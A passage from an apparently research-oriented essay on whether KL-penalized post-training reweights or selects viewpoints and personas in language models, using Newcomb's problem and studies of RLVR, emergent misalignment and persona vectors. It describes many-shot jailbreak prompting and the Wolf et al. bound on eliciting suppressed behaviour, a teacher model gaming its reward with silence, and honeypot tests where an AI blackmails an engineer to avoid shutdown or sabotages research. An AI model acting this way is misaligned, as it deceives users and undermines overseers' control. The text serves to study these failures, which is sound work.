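| limit at 0 | 29% | 100% | 100% |

The model shifts toward two-boxing although no rater favoured it, but the split between one-boxing and two-boxing never goes past about 29 to 71, however small β becomes. In the limit, the reward removes all the informal essays, which leaves 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of one-boxing text and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of two-boxing text. The log odds of one-boxing change by ln(0.5/0.8), or −0.47 nats, so a single sentence that raises them by 2 nats more than undoes the change. More rounds of training can't push the split past this limit, since they only act like a smaller β.

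Most of the change is within the viewpoints. In the limit, the divergence from the base model is ln(1/0.68), or 0.386 nats, since 68% of the original essays are formal. Song and Zhu's split attributes 0.024 nats to the change of weights and 0.361 to the change of style within each viewpoint (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). Someone who looked only at the total might greatly overestimate how much training moved the model's opinions.

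With a yes-or-no reward and small β, if any of the losing side's text passes, that side keeps a weight proportional to its original weight times its pass rate. If none passes, its weight approaches zero, as with the reward for the conclusion.

Learned reward models give graded scores, so small differences in style can matter a great deal. Suppose the formal two-boxing essays score 1.00 and the formal one-boxing essays score 0.99, perhaps because the phrases raters prefer fit more naturally in a two-boxing argument. At β = 0.001, the 0.01 gap adds another 10 nats against one-boxing. The reward is still about style, but its effect on the conclusion is as large as in the first example.

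A developer who notices such a side effect can correct for it in the reward. In the yes-or-no case, adding β × ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47β, to the score of every formal one-boxing essay brings the limit back to 40/60 while still removing informal text. GX-Chen and colleagues use a similar correction to make all sufficiently good outputs equally probable at the optimum, adding β times a log ratio of base probabilities to the reward of each. For Newcomb's problem, a developer would first have to choose a target split, which the theorem does not determine.

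### The price of dropping a viewpoint

Developers often watch the KL divergence during training, and some set a budget for it. A small budget does not necessarily protect minority opinions, or even majority ones. Dropping the 60% viewpoint entirely produces a divergence of only ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, as found earlier, provided that the two viewpoints have no texts in common.

If they do overlap, the KL divergence is even lower. The base model's probability for any text is at least 0.4 times the one-boxer's, because the other term in the sum can't be negative. The log ratio of the one-boxer's probability to the base model's is therefore at most ln(1/0.4), and so is its average, the KL divergence. By the same argument, turning the whole model into any viewpoint of weight w requires a KL divergence of at most ln(1/w), which is 2.3 nats for a viewpoint with 10% of the weight and 4.6 nats for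 one with 1%. The 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for descriptive writing would be enough to turn the whole model into a viewpoint that started with 0.25% of the weight.

The divergence is also almost the same whether a viewpoint becomes rare or disappears. By the two-way formula, cutting two-boxing from 60% to 1% gives a divergence of 0.86 nats. Removing the last 1% adds only 0.06 nats, even though the two models would respond very differently to a user trying to prompt the viewpoint back.

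*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety argument on this arithmetic. Its base model predicts trusted people by Bayesian averaging over many hypotheses about how they behave. In a new situation, such a model can't rule out simple behaviour that those people would never show, so it gives that behaviour some probability. A reward-seeking model can then switch to that behaviour for a one-off KL penalty, however long the behaviour continues. The theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that averages over all computer programs and that no computer can run, so it doesn't apply directly to language models.

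In another experiment, a language model played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The base model was Mixtral, an open-weight model, which also wrote the student's lines. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a fairly high score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, because after those, more silence was already likely under the base model. In effect, the trained model's own output became the prompt that kept it silent. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time.

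Cohen and colleagues advise developers to measure total divergence rather than divergence per token. In the Newcomb example, 0.92 nats spread over a 500-token essay is less than 0.002 nats per token, which looks like almost no change. A divergence budget does guard against text that is wildly improbable under the base model, but it can't guard well against the loss of a viewpoint, because the surviving viewpoints were already probable.

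### One prompt at a time

So far, the base model has written essays with a 40/60 split, as if every user typed the same neutral request. Real training covers many prompts. *EXACT* (2026) derives the optimum for one fixed prompt x, and the mixture formula carries over directly. The starting weights are now p(i|x), the weights that the viewpoints hold after the model has read the prompt, and the trained weights are proportional to

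p(i|x) × Z_i(x)

where Z_i(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over viewpoint i's answers to that prompt. In log odds, three terms add up: the original split, the evidence in the prompt and the effect of the reward.

With the same reward for one-boxing and the milder β = 1, training raises the weight of one-boxing from 40% to 64% under a neutral prompt. If the prompt contains the sentence about how rich one-boxers get, the weight rises from 67% to 84%. If it contains one two-boxing sentence worth 2 nats, the weight rises from 8% to 20%. The reward adds exactly 1 nat to the log-odds of one-boxing each time, but the percentages rise by different amounts because they start at different levels.

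The reward may depend on the prompt. Suppose a user asks for a defence of two-boxing, and the base model complies 99% of the time. If the training set includes this request and the reward still depends only on the conclusion, then at β = 0.1 the optimal model answers with a one-boxing essay 99.6% of the time. Raters would presumably object to that. If they instead reward the model for doing what the user asked, the same training run makes one-boxing more common for neutral prompts and two-boxing more common for this one, so a single pair of weights can't describe the model.

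The theorem also doesn't determine how the model answers prompts outside the training set. The training score is an average over the training prompts, as *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) writes out explicitly for a model that answers questions about images. A prompt outside that set contributes nothing to the average, so any answer to it is equally consistent with the optimum. Suppose all the training prompts about Newcomb's problem are in English. One model one-boxes in English and goes back to 40/60 in French, a second one-boxes in both languages, and a third one-boxes in English and always two-boxes in French. If they match on the training prompts, all three get the same score. The theorem gives no reason to expect one over the others, and the outcome depends on how the network generalizes.

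The earlier calculation, in which five sentences restored the old odds, therefore depends on the reward shifting the log odds by 10 nats for the longer prompt as well. This could happen because such prompts were in training and earned the same rewards, or because the shift carries over in full. If only half of it carries over, three sentences are more than enough, but five may be too few if training makes the network less responsive to exactly this kind of prompt.

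Song and Zhu tested how far shifts carry over to other prompts. They trained a model of 9 billion parameters to choose the next in a series of safety tests, then gave it six versions of the task that it hadn't seen, with new wording, different answer codes or related scenarios. The trained preferences carried over, but more weakly than on the original prompts. On an unrelated physics task, the changes were negligible. Picking one of seven options is very different from arguing a philosophical position, so I would not rely on these results for Newcomb's problem, but they do show that a shift on one prompt may not fully carry over to another.

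Averaging the divergence over prompts also makes a lost viewpoint hard to notice. If one training prompt in a thousand concerns Newcomb's problem, eliminating two-boxing answers to those prompts adds less than 0.001 nats to the average.

### What it means to select a viewpoint

When people say that training has selected one viewpoint, they may mean any of three things. The strictest meaning is that every other viewpoint has a weight of exactly zero, which is possible for the filtered model but not for the optimum at any β above zero. A much weaker meaning is that the others have negligible weight when the prompt gives no hint. An intermediate meaning is that the others stay negligible under every prompt that provides up to a stated amount of evidence in their favour, say 20 nats.

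With "negligible" set at 1%, the reward for the conclusion gives these answers:

| Meaning of "one-boxing is selected" | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing has zero weight | no | no |
| Two-boxing is below 1% by default | yes | yes |
| Two-boxing is below 1% under any prompt worth up to 20 nats | no | yes |

A viewpoint with 1% weight is 4.6 nats behind in log odds. At β = 0.1, two-boxing starts 9.6 nats behind, so a prompt that shifts the log odds 5 nats towards it raises its weight to 1%. At β = 0.001, the same increase takes a shift of about 995 nats. Default behaviour alone can't separate these two models, because both almost always one-box by default.

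Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a trained model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component. They prove that if the bad component has any weight, some prompt brings it out. The number of sentences this takes is roughly the sum of log(1/weight) and a constant, divided by the evidence each sentence supplies for the bad component. The constant depends on how completely the bad component must take over. For Llama models, they estimate the logarithm at 18 to 30 nats and the evidence at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. Without the constant, these estimates give one to six sentences.

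Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, fine-tuned to be disagreeable, as a stand-in for one. They fed its text to the original chat model. From their fitted values, they predicted that about three sentences would be enough to shift the original model's behavior, which was close to what they observed.

Their proof assumes that each new sentence adds evidence, however long the prompt already is, although they also cover the case where the amount declines slowly. In a dispute like Newcomb's problem, the evidence might run out, because one-boxers sometimes quote two-boxers at length in order to rebut them. If one one-boxing document in a million consists of ordinary two-boxing text up to its final rebuttal, then no prompt made of such text can provide more than ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, nats of evidence that the writer is a two-boxer.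 That is enough to undo a shift of 10 nats, but not one of 1,000. Even after a shift of 1,000 nats, the model would continue the prompt with two-boxing arguments until the quotation ended, and a reader could distinguish it from a two-boxer only when the rebuttal came.

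## The view that training only reweights the viewpoints

This view combines an account of what a base model is with the theorem that KL-penalized training amounts to a Bayesian update. If both are right, training only makes the model write some things more often and others less often, and the trained model writes nothing that the base model couldn't have written.

### A model as a simulator

The account of the base model comes largely from *Simulators*, an essay by janus (2022) that compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student writes in an exam, but if the student fails, the failure is the student's and not the laws'. Another student under the same laws may pass. Similarly, janus calls the network a *simulator*, a fixed rule for continuing text, and the characters in the text *simulacra*. Beliefs and goals belong to the characters, not the network.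 A two-boxing essay therefore shows what kind of writer the prompt suggested, and another prompt to the same network may produce a one-boxer.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and answers questions about it, but a chatbot can play without picking one. When the user gives up and asks for the answer, the model names an object that fits all its earlier replies, and if the user regenerates that answer, the model may name a different object. On their account, the model maintains many possible characters at once, and the conversation narrows them down.

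Xie and colleagues' theory of in-context learning treats this narrowing as Bayesian inference, in which each new piece of text shifts weight among hidden concepts. The model's own output also counts as evidence. If a base model begins an essay split 40 to 60 between the two views and its first paragraph happens to favour one-boxing, the rest usually will too.

janus wrote about models trained only to predict text, and contrasted them with reinforcement learning, which in the essay's terms produces agents by default. But the essay also treats the instruction-following of InstructGPT, an early post-trained model from OpenAI, as a subset of the patterns already present in human writing. The theorem supplies the missing link, because at the optimum a reward multiplies the viewpoints' weights just as a prompt does. Developers can even get a rudimentary assistant without any post-training. Marks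 and colleagues describe an early method that gave a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant and let it continue with a fifteenth. On the reweighting view, post-training makes the effect of such a prompt permanent.

### Why enough evidence outweighs any prior

Suppose training has cut a viewpoint's weight to about one in ten trillion, which puts it 30 nats behind its rival in log odds. Suppose also that the context consists of text by writers who hold that viewpoint. Each sentence shifts the log odds, and the average shift toward that viewpoint is a KL divergence, so it is positive unless both viewpoints assign the same probabilities to sentences.

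If the evidence for the suppressed viewpoint continues to average 2 nats per sentence, the total keeps growing while the deficit stays at 30. Some sentences will favor the other viewpoint, but these fluctuations matter less as the total grows. If the sentences are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 nats each, the two viewpoints are level on average after 15 sentences, give or take 12 nats. After 60, the suppressed viewpoint is 90 nats ahead on average, give or take 23. A deficit of 300 nats would take ten times as many sentences to cancel, but the evidence would still eventually exceed it.

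Wolf and colleagues use the same reasoning in their theorem about behaviours that training makes rare. The reasoning fails if the weight is exactly zero or if there is not enough evidence.

### How little training seems to change

Early evidence suggested that post-training adds little to a model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. This led to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats to use when responding to users.

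Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and the differences shrank as the answers went on.

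Reweighting would explain why the differences between the base and trained models shrank. Suppose training raised the weight on one-boxing from 40% to 99.99%, and the opening of an essay supplies 10 nats of evidence for one-boxing. Given that opening, the base model also puts a weight of 99.99% on one-boxing, so the two models agree on almost every token after it.

If a single early token determines which side a 500-token essay takes, two models can match on the other 499 tokens and still produce essays that argue for opposite sides by default. Agreement on most tokens therefore supports the claim that training works by reweighting, but it doesn't show that the reweighting is mild.

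Post-training has grown a great deal since 2023, mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, but the changes it makes to a model still seem to be concentrated. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the gains to large changes in a minority of tokens, and argues that this happens because the training signal focuses on tokens to which the model gave low probability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing the distribution of outputs, without reshaping the network's internal representations of reasoning errors.

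### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Mathematics allows a stricter test than philosophy because a program can check whether an answer is correct. If training only reweights the viewpoints, the base model should be able to solve every problem the trained model can, given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9% higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

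A base model might score higher in such a comparison through lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained on the solutions of a stronger model, outperformed its base model at every k, presumably because the stronger model supplied solutions that the base model would hardly ever write.

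These results fit the idea that training reuses what the base model already contains, but the theorem doesn't predict that base models will overtake trained ones. With a yes-or-no reward, the optimum adds 1/β to the log odds of a correct answer on every problem. At β = 0.1, if the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the trained model solves it 96% of the time. No problem gets harder, so pass@k should rise at every k. Yue and colleagues mostly trained without a KL penalty, but when they added one with β = 0.001, first-attempt success stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

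Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers an explanation that applies the tilt to strategies rather than single answers. A network can't adjust its answers to each problem separately, because it uses the same strategies for many problems. In Liu's model, training multiplies each strategy's weight by the exponential of its average success across all problems. A strategy that rarely works therefore loses weight on every problem, including the few that no other strategy solves.

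In a small example, strategy A always solves eight problems out of ten, and strategy B always solves the other two. The base model uses each strategy half the time, and training moves the split to 99 to 1 in favor of A.

| Attempts per problem | Solved by base model | Solved by trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 79% |
| 4 | 94% | 81% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

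The trained model still contains strategy B and will use it if given a hint or a thousand attempts. Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in average first-attempt success makes at least one problem harder. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can concentrate on it without making any problem harder. Liu also shows that if the model could adjust its strategies separately for each problem, idealized training would never lower success on any problem.

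Base models may overtake trained ones less often than Yue and colleagues' curves suggest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from post-training, reports the familiar pattern for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. After training, first-attempt success rose by 2.1 percentage points, but success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Gaps of a few points can be noise. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested nine public models and counted a reversal only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger one. One model narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for multiple tests.

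The limit on answer length is part of the problem, because base models often ramble until they run out of tokens and graders mark the answer wrong. On 1,060 new competition problems, with a generous limit of about 32,000 tokens, Yang confirmed reversals in two models with 1.5 billion parameters but not in two with 7 billion.

Yang also found that training affects equally hard problems very differently. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and never solved the other. The theorem's uniform shift can't produce this difference, since it would have raised both by the same 3.6 nats. Liu's shared strategies could produce it if the two problems depend on different strategies. Yang's explanation is instead that training can amplify a wrong answer when most of the base model's errors converge on it.

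Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that reinforcement learning does reach new solutions. Some problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, which hid the gain. They attribute this loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. On two hard benchmarks, a further 15 passes through the training problems raised first-attempt success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

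Still, 256 failures don't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Training may only have raised a small probability to a useful one.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build complex solutions that were absent from the base model by improving the simple steps that make them up. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the solution about 60% of the time. Someone who looks at the steps will call this reweighting, though it may well look like a new ability to anyone who sees only the finished solutions.

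In practice, though, a model receives no reward to learn from on problems it never answers correctly during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems need some outside structure before reward can help, and presents a curriculum as a way to get beyond the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a similar point, and recommends treating the discovery of new solutions as a separate task from preserving rare ones and making reliable ones more frequent.

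The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning from checked answers mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already had, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Whether the exceptions count as new abilities depends heavily on how many attempts the base model gets. That question matters less for disputes such as Newcomb's problem, because the pretraining text already contains plenty of arguments for both sides. The more relevant finding is that training can make a strategy rare on problems where it was the only one that worked, even though the reward wasn't designed to discourage it.

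### Objections and replies

Any distribution can be written as a mixture, so being able to describe a model as a weighted sum of viewpoints is no evidence that the viewpoints are real parts of it. Defenders reply that some decompositions correspond to structure inside the network. Marks and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that tend to stand for recognizable concepts. Researchers can usually apply an autoencoder trained on a base model to the post-trained version, so post-training seems to leave most of the concepts in place. This doesn't show that post-training preserves viewpoints, because a model could keep its concepts of a predictor and a payoff but lose any tendency to argue for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

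janus gives another reason for caution. It is natural to think of a base model as a distribution of agents from which the prompt selects one, but most prompts that produce coherent text never occur in the training data. A model can write a defence of one-boxing by a medieval grain merchant, although presumably no such merchant is in the corpus. A defender can extend the list of viewpoints to include every writer that the model could compose. The longer that list becomes, however, the harder it is to find an observation that would count against the view.

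A more practical objection is that a viewpoint may be effectively lost if only an extremely long prompt can bring it back. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied this with a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as using 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. They could list every valid solution and group them by first number and operation. In one training run, first-attempt success rose from 5% to 29% between an early and a late checkpoint, while the share of valid solutions the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

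The model no longer started most of the lost solutions. For groups of solutions that it rarely entered, it completed one in 1.8% of attempts on its own, but in 21.2% when Zhou and Li supplied only the opening, for example "Let me try: 4 *". Its token probabilities also changed 16 times as much before the first calculation as after it. This is good evidence for reweighting, although asking the model to use other methods didn't restore the variety. Blending some of the late model's layers with those of an earlier checkpoint raised the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing first-attempt success.

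Yang's results are less favourable to the view. After training, the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. Even when Yang started it off with up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning, it failed on most of these problems. A defender can say that the right solution survives with a tiny weight, or that a correct opening is weak evidence because the model often starts well before going wrong. Either might be true, but the distinction matters little to a user who supplies several pages of correct reasoning and still gets the wrong answer.

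The last objection is that people can argue for positions they reject. A philosopher who has two-boxed for thirty years can write a good defence of one-boxing for a student debate, and we wouldn't call her a mixture of two philosophers. So when a trained model defends two-boxing on request, it may be using a skill at advocacy rather than a two-boxing viewpoint that survived training. janus compares a base model to an agnostic politician, who could "play devil's advocate for the opposing party without batting an eye". Unlike that politician, the philosopher has a position of her own, and a trained model that one-boxes in nearly every unprompted essay looks more like her.

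Asking a model to argue for a viewpoint doesn't show whether it is a mixture of viewpoints or has a settled view, because it could comply in either case. It is more informative to test whether arguments sway the model when it hasn't been asked to agree with them. Suppose a conversation contains several pages of two-boxing argument, and the user then asks for the model's own answer to a different decision problem. If the model is a mixture, those pages are evidence about who is writing, so its answer should shift towards what two-boxers say. A model with a settled view would change its answer only if the arguments were persuasive.

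## The view that training selects one character

On the second view of post-training, a trained model's default answers come from one character with fairly stable traits. When the model defends some other position, that character is writing on request, as the philosopher with a position of her own can do. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated this view most fully in February 2026 and named it the persona selection model.

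### The Assistant as a character

In a chat product, the network writes one side of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". A base model can already do this by drawing on the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its pretraining text, but that text doesn't settle whether this Assistant is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. According to the persona selection model, the base model has a distribution over these possibilities, and post-training updates it. Each training episode pairs a prompt with an answer, and it shifts weight toward versions of the Assistant that would have given that answer and away from versions that would have done the opposite. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting the finished product's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

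Stated formally, this view says that training produces a distribution over versions of the Assistant rather than a single character, and the conversation can still shift that distribution. For example, some users get a model to answer harmful requests by filling the prompt with dozens of examples in which the Assistant complies. On this theory, the examples are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant in this conversation complies with everything.

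So the theory doesn't require any character's weight to reach zero, and formally it is a kind of reweighting. It differs from the simulator account mainly in which characters it predicts will have most of the weight after training. If most of the weight is on similar characters, ordinary prompts will produce variations on the Assistant, and only unusual prompts will produce a very different character.

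The theory also allows for things that a simple story of choosing among characters would exclude. Post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax Claude uses to call software tools, which no character in the pretraining text knew. The network can also stop playing a character. When a user's whole message was a placeholder from a programming template, Claude Opus 4.5 continued it as a Python script. And the network can portray the Assistant badly. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the network had learned two things about the Assistant that conflict in this case, that it knows arithmetic and that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about sums.

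This view leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network has no goals and simply runs the character, as an operating system runs a program.

### The assumption that goes beyond the theorem

Suppose one answer y to a prompt x earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. For a character i who gives that answer with probability p_i(y|x), the average of exp(reward/β) is

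Z_i(x) = 1 + p_i(y|x) × (exp(1/β) − 1)

As β falls to zero, exp(1/β) becomes so large that the 1 no longer matters, and the ratio of two characters' Z values approaches the ratio of their probabilities of giving answer y. The new weights are then proportional to

p(i|x) × p_i(y|x)

where p(i|x) is the character's weight after the model has read the prompt. If the prompt favours no character, this is w_i × p_i(y|x). It is an ordinary Bayesian update for someone who has read the answer y and wants to know who wrote it, which is also how the persona selection model describes a training episode.

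In this limit, however, the trained model always answers x with y, whichever character is writing, so the new weights don't affect its answer to x. They can only affect its answers to other prompts, and the theorem doesn't determine that effect because it applies to each prompt separately.

The persona selection model fills this gap by assuming that the weights are shared, because the same Assistant answers every prompt. If neither prompt favours any character, the probability of an answer y′ to a new prompt x′ becomes

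[sum over i of w_i × p_i(y|x) × p_i(y′|x′)] / [sum over i of w_i × p_i(y|x)]

A base model that treats a whole conversation as the work of one character would make the same prediction if x and y appeared before x′ in its prompt. Training on an example should therefore have much the same effect as showing the model that example, except that the effect is permanent.

An example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the Assistant could be a careful engineer (with a weight of 90%), a careless one (9%) or a saboteur (1%). When asked for an ordinary program, the careful engineer writes one with a serious security hole 0.1% of the time, the careless one 5% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time. If the user asks for an insecure program, say for a class on computer security, all three comply 90% of the time.

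| Version of the Assistant | Starting weight | After one unrequested hole | After two | After one requested hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful engineer | 90% | 9% | 0.03% | 90% |
| Careless engineer | 9% | 43% | 8% | 9% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 48% | 92% | 1% |

Suppose the model is then asked what it wishes for. If the saboteur expresses a wish to harm people 40% of the time and the engineers never do, the model's rate of such answers rises from 0.4% to 19% after one training example and to 37% after two, although no example mentioned harming anyone. If each prompt had its own mixture weights instead, the rate would stay at 0.4%.

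Marks and colleagues describe a case in which the two possibilities give the same answers in training but have different implications for honesty on other topics. A base model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. With shared weights, the likely result is a version of Alice who lies about the Olympics and may lie about other things too. But the network could also learn to write as Bob whenever the Olympics come up and as Alice the rest of the time. In that case neither character is lying, and there is no reason to expect dishonesty elsewhere.

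### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for shared weights is an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's code contained a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance expressing a wish to harm or dominate humans. The original GPT-4o almost never answered like this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

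Their controls make it hard to attribute the effect to fine-tuning in general. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but requested for educational purposes. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming.

The educational control resembles the last column of the table, and developers have since turned the idea into a technique called inoculation prompting. They keep the undesirable answers in the training data but change the prompts so that the user explicitly requests them. Models trained this way on insecure code don't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. A less psychological explanation is that a model that already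 writes insecure code on request gives the new examples high probability, so training has little to change. The two explanations are closely related, because an answer that every version of the Assistant would give isn't evidence for one version over another.

Critics of the persona selection model object that it could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code on the internet comes from careless or badly taught programmers, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed friendly, the theory's supporters could have said that training selected a well-meaning but sloppy engineer.

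In the toy numbers, suppose careless engineers leave serious holes as often as saboteurs do, half the time. After one training example, the careless engineer has 88% of the weight and is by far the most likely explanation. But the saboteur's weight has also risen, from 1% to 10%, because the careful engineer's weight has shifted to the other two. The theory predicts more malicious answers than the original model gave, and this can happen without malice being the most likely explanation. Defenders add that many of the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes.

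The theory predicts the direction of a change much better than its size. In the table's version, each hole favours the saboteur over the careless engineer by ten to one, or 2.3 nats. Over 6,000 independent examples, that comes to almost 14,000 nats, which would leave the careless engineer with almost no weight. The saboteur's weight settles at 10% only if the two leave holes exactly equally often. A rate of 20% is compatible with the theory, since a saboteur needn't reveal himself in every answer, but the theory didn't predict it.

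Other experiments are harder to explain in reverse. After training to use archaic names for birds, a model answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names is clearly more likely to be writing in the 19th century. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The character that carried over in that case changes with the date, so the same weights don't imply the same conduct in every context.

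Training can shape the Assistant without showing examples of its behavior. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. The theorem about rewarded answers doesn't cover such documents, but under the persona selection model they are another source of evidence about the character.

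### What researchers found inside the networks

If training and prompting both shift weight among characters, we might expect both to act on the same internal quantities. Wang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to examine GPT-4o models with emergent misalignment. They found several features that were more active in these models than in the original. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Increasing its activation made the model's behaviour worse, and decreasing it suppressed the misalignment.

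Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the network's activity, a *persona vector*, for each of several traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They found each vector by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. Pushing the activity along the vector produces the trait. Training data, system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and examples in the prompt all move the activity along the same vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training shifts a persona much as conditioning would.

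Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis" among the characters a model can play, with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. When they pushed a model's activations toward the other end, it seemed to lose its identity as an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved the activations in that direction without intervention, which made the model behave less like an assistant. The same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters with Assistant-like traits. Post-training therefore appears to have moved the model's default character to one end of an existing range.

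These findings are evidence against the idea that post-training builds the Assistant from nothing, but we can't infer the weights in a mixture from a position on an axis. Suppose training moves the average activity halfway from a kind character to a cruel one. The model might now write as each of them half the time, or it might always write as one moderately unkind character. The average would be the same in both cases. Marks and colleagues also caution that representations left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, in which case the evidence makes training seem to reuse more than it does.

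One of their own experiments suggests that training can spread further than the theory predicts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, one the Assistant prefers and one it strongly dislikes, and had the model write the result of the flip. In one example, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant a plan for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference held across 50 variants, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes near-even odds.

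The flip is on the user's side of the dialogue, so a network that only predicted text containing a suitable Assistant should also have stayed near even odds. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, that the network may have acquired preferences of its own, or that it may have learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Partly for this reason, they consider it somewhat too strong to equate fine-tuning with conditioning.

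### Training that stayed narrow

In emergent misalignment, the effects of training spread where nobody wanted them to. Developers usually have the opposite problem of getting good behaviour to spread. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with "honeypots", fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

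To correct the misbehavior, the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the AI declines to misbehave. This had little effect. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction that drew out the model's ethical reasoning, and trained on those answers with the instruction removed. This worked far better. They also tried a dataset in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice.

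| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Declines the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Declines, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Declines, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

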